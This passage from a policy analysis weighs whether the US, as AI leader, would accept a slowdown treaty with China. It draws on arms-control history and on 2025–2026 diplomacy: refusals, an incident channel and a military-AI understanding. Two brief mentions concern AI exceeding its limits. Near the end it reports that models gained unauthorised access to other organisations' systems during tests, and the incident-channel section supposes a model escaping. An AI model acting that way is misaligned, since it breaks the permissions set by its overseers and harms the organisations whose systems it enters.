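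Vaynman's 225 agreements include some between equals and some that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Inequality clearly does not rule out an agreement, but terms dictated after a war are weak evidence of what a leading country would accept voluntarily. Agreements on conventional forces usually preserve the existing balance. In a minority of them, the stronger side has accepted a smaller advantage or even parity. This makes most sense when that side thinks the imbalance is dangerous or, like Britain in 1921, can no longer afford to maintain it.

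A quantitative study by Tobias Risse, summarised in the Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, suggests that the weaker side may be more reluctant to support arms control. Smaller countries whose rival is a major power support it less, because major powers can shape the terms to restrict their rivals more than themselves. Rivalry between two major powers increases both the disadvantages and the benefits of arms control, and has little effect on their support for it. China is a major power, so the second result fits it better. But if the United States had enough of a lead to dictate terms, China might become less supportive for the same reason that smaller countries are.

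*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* compares 22 agreements signed since the First World War to see which combinations of conditions accompany success and failure. Limits on national forces were more likely to fail between rival great powers, and so were agreements between such rivals that delegated nothing to a separate body. The first finding is discouraging for a slowdown treaty, which would put national limits on two rival great powers. The second suggests giving the treaty's technical body real authority, which the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts by letting either country veto the body's decisions.

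Domestic politics may matter as much as the balance of power. In a 2014 dissertation with the same title as the later book, Vaynman tested data on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007 and found that changes of leadership and public unrest made agreements more likely, even after controlling for other causes. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in negotiating. When the rival's politics change, the government becomes less sure and may risk a treaty with strict inspections, as Washington did after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. A country that is ahead and refuses a treaty because it distrusts its rival may therefore have reason to reconsider before it has proof that the rival has become more trustworthy.

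Leading countries have also used treaties to gain an advantage. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John D. Maurer argues that policymakers have pursued advantage alongside disarmament and stability, and that the Nixon administration combined all three in the ABM Treaty. In *What History Can Teach* (2020), Cameron adds that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. An AI treaty could similarly help the leader and the follower stay ahead of all other countries, and the leader would overlook this gain if it compared itself only with the follower.

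### What an exit clause offers a leader

A country that is ahead may be more willing to sign a treaty it can leave. Negotiators need to include a right to withdraw, because under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a country generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that does not mention withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied the withdrawal terms of 86 agreements. Finke places the four months' notice proposed for an AI treaty at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in those agreements, so most required longer. A long notice period delays the leader's own exit, but it also reassures the leader that the follower cannot leave suddenly. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock and colleagues, 2020) describes a theory that withdrawal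 clauses with long notice periods attract more members to environmental treaties. Those treaties usually have many members and no single rival whose sudden departure would be dangerous, so the theory may not apply to an AI treaty.

Finke also surveyed how eight comparable arms control and environmental treaties end. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most of the arms treaties let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003, though many members do not recognise its withdrawal. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, before the treaty expired, but did not formally leave.

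Finke would therefore limit an AI agreement to five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The leading country would know it could not be bound indefinitely, but the approaching deadline would give both sides a reason to prepare for a race.

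An exit clause protects a leader's right to resume development, but not necessarily its lead. Under a freeze that works, a leader that withdraws is still ahead. Under a common ceiling at the leader's present level, a follower seven months behind catches up in seven months. If the treaty requires four months' notice, even a leader that gives notice on the first day will have only three months of its lead left when it withdraws. A leader worried about being trapped by such a ceiling should ask for a higher ceiling or a freeze, because a shorter notice period would help it only in the first few months.

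### Ten cases compared

The table gives the position of the leader in each negotiation and about ten years later.

| Limit | Who led | Who proposed it | Did the leader accept? | The lead ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armies, 1899 | Germany | Russia | No | Kept, though Germany feared losing it by 1914 |
| Capital ships, 1921–22 | Britain, with the United States expected to overtake it | United States | Yes | Parity between the two |
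| Atomic weapons, 1946 | United States | United States | Its own offer, which the Soviet Union rejected | Monopoly lost in 1949, larger arsenal kept |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | United States in most designs | United States and Britain | Yes | Kept in compact warheads |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | United States | Britain | Yes | Lost to a secret Soviet programme |
| MIRVs, 1970 | United States | Both, on incompatible terms | No | Kept in total warheads, lost in those on land-based missiles |
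| Missile defence, 1972 | United States in design, but with no working system | United States | Yes | Neither country built a nationwide defence |
| Space-based defences, 1986 | United States | Soviet Union | No | Kept, but without a usable weapon |
| All nuclear tests, 1996–99 | United States | Many countries, including the United States | Signed, but the Senate refused | Kept |
| Cyber weapons, 1998 | United States | Russia | No | Kept in attack, but not in defence |

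Leading countries that refused treaties kept most of their lead for ten years, while those that accepted had mixed results, but this does not show that refusing protected the lead. Germany refused because it expected to keep gaining, and Britain accepted because it expected to be overtaken, so countries whose leads were already secure were more likely to refuse. Separating the effect of refusing from the effect of a secure lead would require comparing countries with equally secure leads that chose differently. The biological weapons case is also a poor measure of what treaties do, because Nixon had given up the American programme before the treaty existed.

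The ten cases are not independent, because the United States led in eight of them, usually against the Soviet Union or Russia, and officials learned from one negotiation to the next. Some entries also depend on judgement calls, such as which warheads to count in the MIRV case.

The cases disprove the claims that leading countries never accept limits and that they always lose their lead if they refuse. They cannot show how likely a government is to keep a lead by refusing, especially one as short as the current American lead in AI models, which is seven months. By comparison, the atomic monopoly lasted four years, and the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs about four years after the United States.

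## What Washington and Beijing did in 2025 and 2026

If governments follow the strategic-lead argument, the country that is ahead will refuse limits on frontier AI, and its rival will welcome any that would help it catch up. In September 2026 the United States did refuse, but China did not welcome a slowdown either. The two governments reached several small agreements on AI that autumn, but none limits how fast or how far either can develop it.

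### American refusals

The Trump administration opposed international control of AI long before Amodei called for a slower pace. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance argued that countries would win the future of AI by building, not by worrying about safety. The United States declined to sign the summit's non-binding statement, which China signed. In July the White House published an action plan, *Winning the Race*, in which it directed officials to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that set AI standards. In September Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. A day earlier, Trump had offered to build an AI system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, so the administration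 did not object to every kind of arms control.

The Paris refusal did little to protect the American lead, because a voluntary statement would not have slowed any American company. The administration may have feared that small commitments would lead to larger ones. Kratsios suggested this in September 2026, when he wrote that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The administration has been more comfortable with international work that it leads. At a G7 press conference in June 2026, officials and the heads of AI companies discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global standards (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*).

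On 13 September, Trump said he wanted to keep the lead over China. He also accepted that AI needed some regulation, but gave no details. Superville and Tang reported that he blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he wrote that the only guardrails the country needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

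Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, made the strategic-lead argument more explicitly on 15 September. He said the United States could not have a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He thought companies could slow down voluntarily. The United States would lose its edge if China ignored the moratorium, or if China caught up to a common limit, but Johnson did not say which he had in mind. He rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, the kind of body that most proposals for a slowdown treaty rely on. But he expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another", so he did not rule out an agreement between the two countries.

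Trump repeated his position on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China. He said AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) says he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* says he opposed "globalist" regulation. Either position would rule out a binding slowdown treaty, but the first would also cover American laws. The second is closer to the language of Kratsios, who had condemned "a globalist scheme of control" in September.

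### Bessent's combination of talks and leadership

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has led the AI talks with China while insisting that the United States stay ahead. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" the United States faced in AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Shortly before the September talks, he told Curi and Caputo that the United States "remains the leader in AI" and was open to discussing how to avoid shared risks. He expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models.

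Anthropic also thinks that the United States should negotiate from strength, but Bessent has not offered to give up any of that strength. Goldstein and Salib would use the threat of holding China back to obtain limits on both countries. Bessent, by contrast, has publicly described the lead as protection. On 20 November he said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

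His reasoning is strongest for dangers from China. Better American models could help defend networks against a Chinese model, but they would not make the American models easier to control. The administration has left that problem mainly to the companies. According to Qi, Bessent said in September that labs should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important.

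### Chinese objections

On 14 September, China's foreign ministry responded to the American debate, in which Amodei had asked for a slower pace while proposing tighter controls on chip sales to China. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper efforts to govern AI and that all countries should promote its open and inclusive development. Guo did not say whether China would accept a limit that applied equally to both countries, though Forlini presents his statement as a rejection of a slowdown.

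Chinese experts were more direct. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, told Qi that a leader wants everyone else to slow down when staying ahead gets harder. He doubted that any company would itself slow down. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University as saying that AI governance should not "lock in existing technological advantages". Ma added that the United States would not constrain China's progress.

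Qi and Chen both write for the state-run Global Times, which is unlikely to publish experts who favour an American proposal. Their articles are good evidence of the arguments Beijing is content for foreign readers to hear, but weaker evidence of what Chinese negotiators would accept in private. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant interviewed by Forlini, thought Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. But he said the two countries still lacked basic agreement on the role of government and on which models to test, so any deal was a long way off.

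Johnson thought a slowdown would make the United States lose its lead, while the Chinese experts thought it would preserve that lead. Both could be right if he meant a moratorium that only American companies observed, and they meant a limit on both countries with American chip controls still in force.

### Why a follower might prefer a ceiling to a freeze

The earlier invented example shows how much the form of a limit matters to the follower. The leader starts at 100 points and gains one a month, while the follower starts at 93. The table gives the gap after two years if the follower gains 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 points a month.

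| Follower's monthly progress | No treaty | Freeze | Common ceiling at 106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11.8 | 7 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 7 | 0 |

A follower that is losing ground can use a freeze to stop the gap from growing, as Russia tried in 1898. A follower that is gaining ends up further behind under a freeze than it would without a treaty. A common ceiling brings the follower level with the leader in all three cases. It might still refuse a ceiling if it expected to take the lead, because a follower gaining 1.2 points a month would overtake the leader after 35 months without a treaty.

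The follower also loses more of its own progress under a freeze than under the ceiling. At 1.2 points a month, it would reach about 122 in two years without a treaty and 106 under the ceiling, but would stay at 93 under the freeze. That matters to a government that wants AI for economic growth as well as for rivalry with the United States. IANS reported that Xi, speaking in Shenzhen, called AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth".

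A ceiling helps a follower only if the follower can reach it. If chip controls slowed the follower to 0.4 points a month, it would need almost three years to get to 106. Amodei's "speed limit" would not close the gap, and the gap would grow if a chip shortage kept the follower below the permitted rate. Beijing therefore had reason to dislike his proposal even if it took the danger seriously.

China's reaction is consistent with an expectation that it will gain on the United States. Qi cites the Stanford report's finding that the gap in model performance is very small, and says that American anxiety comes from China's progress. A consultant at The Asia Group, which advises companies on Asian markets, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia, so a freeze might leave China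 with a smaller disadvantage in compute than continued competition would. Rejecting a freeze makes more sense if Beijing is more optimistic about its chip industry than Epoch AI is, or does not expect Washington to comply.

Washington has not publicly offered China a limit on AI development that would bind both countries, so nobody has tested whether Beijing would accept one. Beijing's conduct shows only that a country that is behind may oppose a slowdown when its proponents say they want to preserve the leader's advantage.

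### What China has proposed instead

China's own proposals mostly concern access to AI. In October 2023, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which affirms every country's right to develop AI and opposes using technological monopolies to hold others back. It also calls for testing and human control. In July 2025, three days after the White House published *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China also supports discussions at the United Nations. According to Chen, Ambassador Jia Guide told the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, that China was helping other countries share the benefits of AI. In Shenzhen, Xi announced $20 million for Asia-Pacific cooperation on digital technology and other subjects.

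These proposals would serve a follower's interests without slowing anyone down. Wider sharing of AI would help countries that have more to learn from others than others have to learn from them. In UN bodies, China can also seek support from developing countries that worry about depending on American companies. The proposals might make AI safer if they led to common testing, but they contain no ceiling on training or compute. This case therefore contradicts the prediction that a follower will welcome limits on the frontier, although China does favour rules that would reduce the leader's advantage.

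### The incident channel

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November. The first meeting was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, during the first visit to China by an American president in nearly nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic.

Bessent then met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York the weekend before the September summit in Washington. Stan reports that the United States proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The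 White House announced the results late on 25 September, and both governments confirmed the channel the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The White House did not define what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was also unclear what each country would have to tell the other. A government might call quickly about an attack by criminals but hesitate to report that its own country's most advanced model had escaped, because the report could reveal a capability that the other side did not know about. The channel is therefore likely to work best for threats from third parties.

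Trump agreed to the channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His stated reason is the most direct evidence that the lead affected what he would accept. Unlike a warning system, a guardrail might reduce that lead.

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared methods could eventually help inspectors check compliance with a treaty, but the countries have not agreed to test each other's models or to block the release of a model that fails. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

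Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their direct line in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the limited test ban. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union had by then been negotiating about nuclear tests for almost five years, while the United States and China have not begun negotiating a limit on AI development.

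### Human control of military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to apply that principle to military AI. He said humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

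Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding appears to extend that principle to conventional operations. It also goes further than either country was willing to go in February 2026, when both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain.

How much further depends on how the understanding will work, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained this. Bessent spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major" actions. The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Human involvement could also range from approving every strike to starting an operation and watching it proceed.

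Nobody could easily verify such a promise. An outside observer of a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer or a computer program made the decision, and a country can change the software in minutes. The leader gives up little under the understanding as long as its commanders want to keep humans involved anyway. It could give up more if AI started to fight much faster than people could decide, since requiring human approval would then reduce the advantage of having better models. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which is true of developing AI but may not always be true of using it.

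On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department moved to tighten its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Washington was therefore willing to act alone to slow China's AI development, while refusing any agreement that would slow its own. The strategic-lead argument recommends this combination. It may also make a later agreement harder to reach, because it supports the Chinese view that American concern about AI is mainly concern about China. Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

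### What American voters prefer

Public opinion does not seem to have forced the administration to refuse. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, asked about 1,000 people to choose between two approaches to AI. One was a careful, controlled approach that would prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. The other was to move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach.

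The wording probably raised support for the careful approach. It was presented as a way to keep dangerous tools away from foreign adversaries, so people who worried mainly about China could choose it too. On another question, which mentioned China by name, half of respondents wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and tests. Only 23% wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. The more popular answer depended on the United States staying strong enough to impose restrictions on others, so it was not clearly support for an equal treaty.

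Gallup asked a more neutral question in the spring of 2025, in a survey of about 3,100 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition. In that survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. But the question did not mention China, and people may be less willing to slow down when told that a rival will not.

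Neither survey included a question about a treaty that would also bind China, and both took place before the incidents and arguments of 2026. The results suggest that an American president could support a slower pace without defying most voters, but they do not show that voters would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres or care enough about the subject to change their vote.

### Other explanations for the refusals

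Commercial interest, rather than a strategic lead, could explain the administration's opposition to a slowdown, which would hurt companies that sell chips and build data centres. Superville and Tang note that Trump continued to support data centres in an election year, even as politicians in both parties distanced themselves from them. But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI supported slowing down despite having a great deal of revenue at stake, so the administration was not simply following the industry's wishes.

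Chip sales are harder to reconcile with a determination to protect the lead. The administration has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, even though chips are the resource in which the United States is furthest ahead. Supporters say the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the chips because it was trying to build its own, which suggests that Beijing also took the possibility of dependence seriously.

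Trump's disbelief in the danger explains more. If he thinks the warnings describe "things that won't happen", he would have no reason to accept a slowdown even if the US had no lead. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Disbelief also helps explain why he resists guardrails at home, including ones that would barely slow development. But his administration does treat AI as dangerous in some ways, since it asked China for a warning system and calls some Chinese models dangerous. It seems to worry much more about attacks and misuse than about developers losing control of their own models. A leader with those beliefs would value staying ahead highly and see little value in a treaty, as in the game-theory models where the risk from racing is small.

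Distrust of China plays a smaller part in these statements than in the published case against a treaty. Trump and Johnson talked about losing the American edge, not about Chinese cheating. In Shenzhen, Trump accepted a promise about military AI that nobody can easily check. This suggests that distrust alone did not determine which agreements he would consider. It does not show that he trusts Xi, because a government can accept such a promise from a rival it distrusts if it expects a violation to do little harm. The administration has been more consistent in its distrust of international institutions, which it expressed in Paris and at the United Nations before anyone in office had to respond to a serious proposal for a slowdown.

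China, too, could reject a freeze for any of several reasons. It may expect to catch up, want the economic growth AI could bring, doubt the danger, or fear what inspectors would learn. Its public statements do not make clear which of these motives apply.

These explanations would be easier to tell apart if a government's view of the danger changed while its lead stayed the same. Developers gave Washington some reason to reconsider in September 2026. Chen reports that on 1 September OpenAI said its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Eight days later Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Trump dismissed the warnings that week. He may not have believed the incidents pointed to a larger danger, or he may have believed it but thought losing to China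 would be worse.
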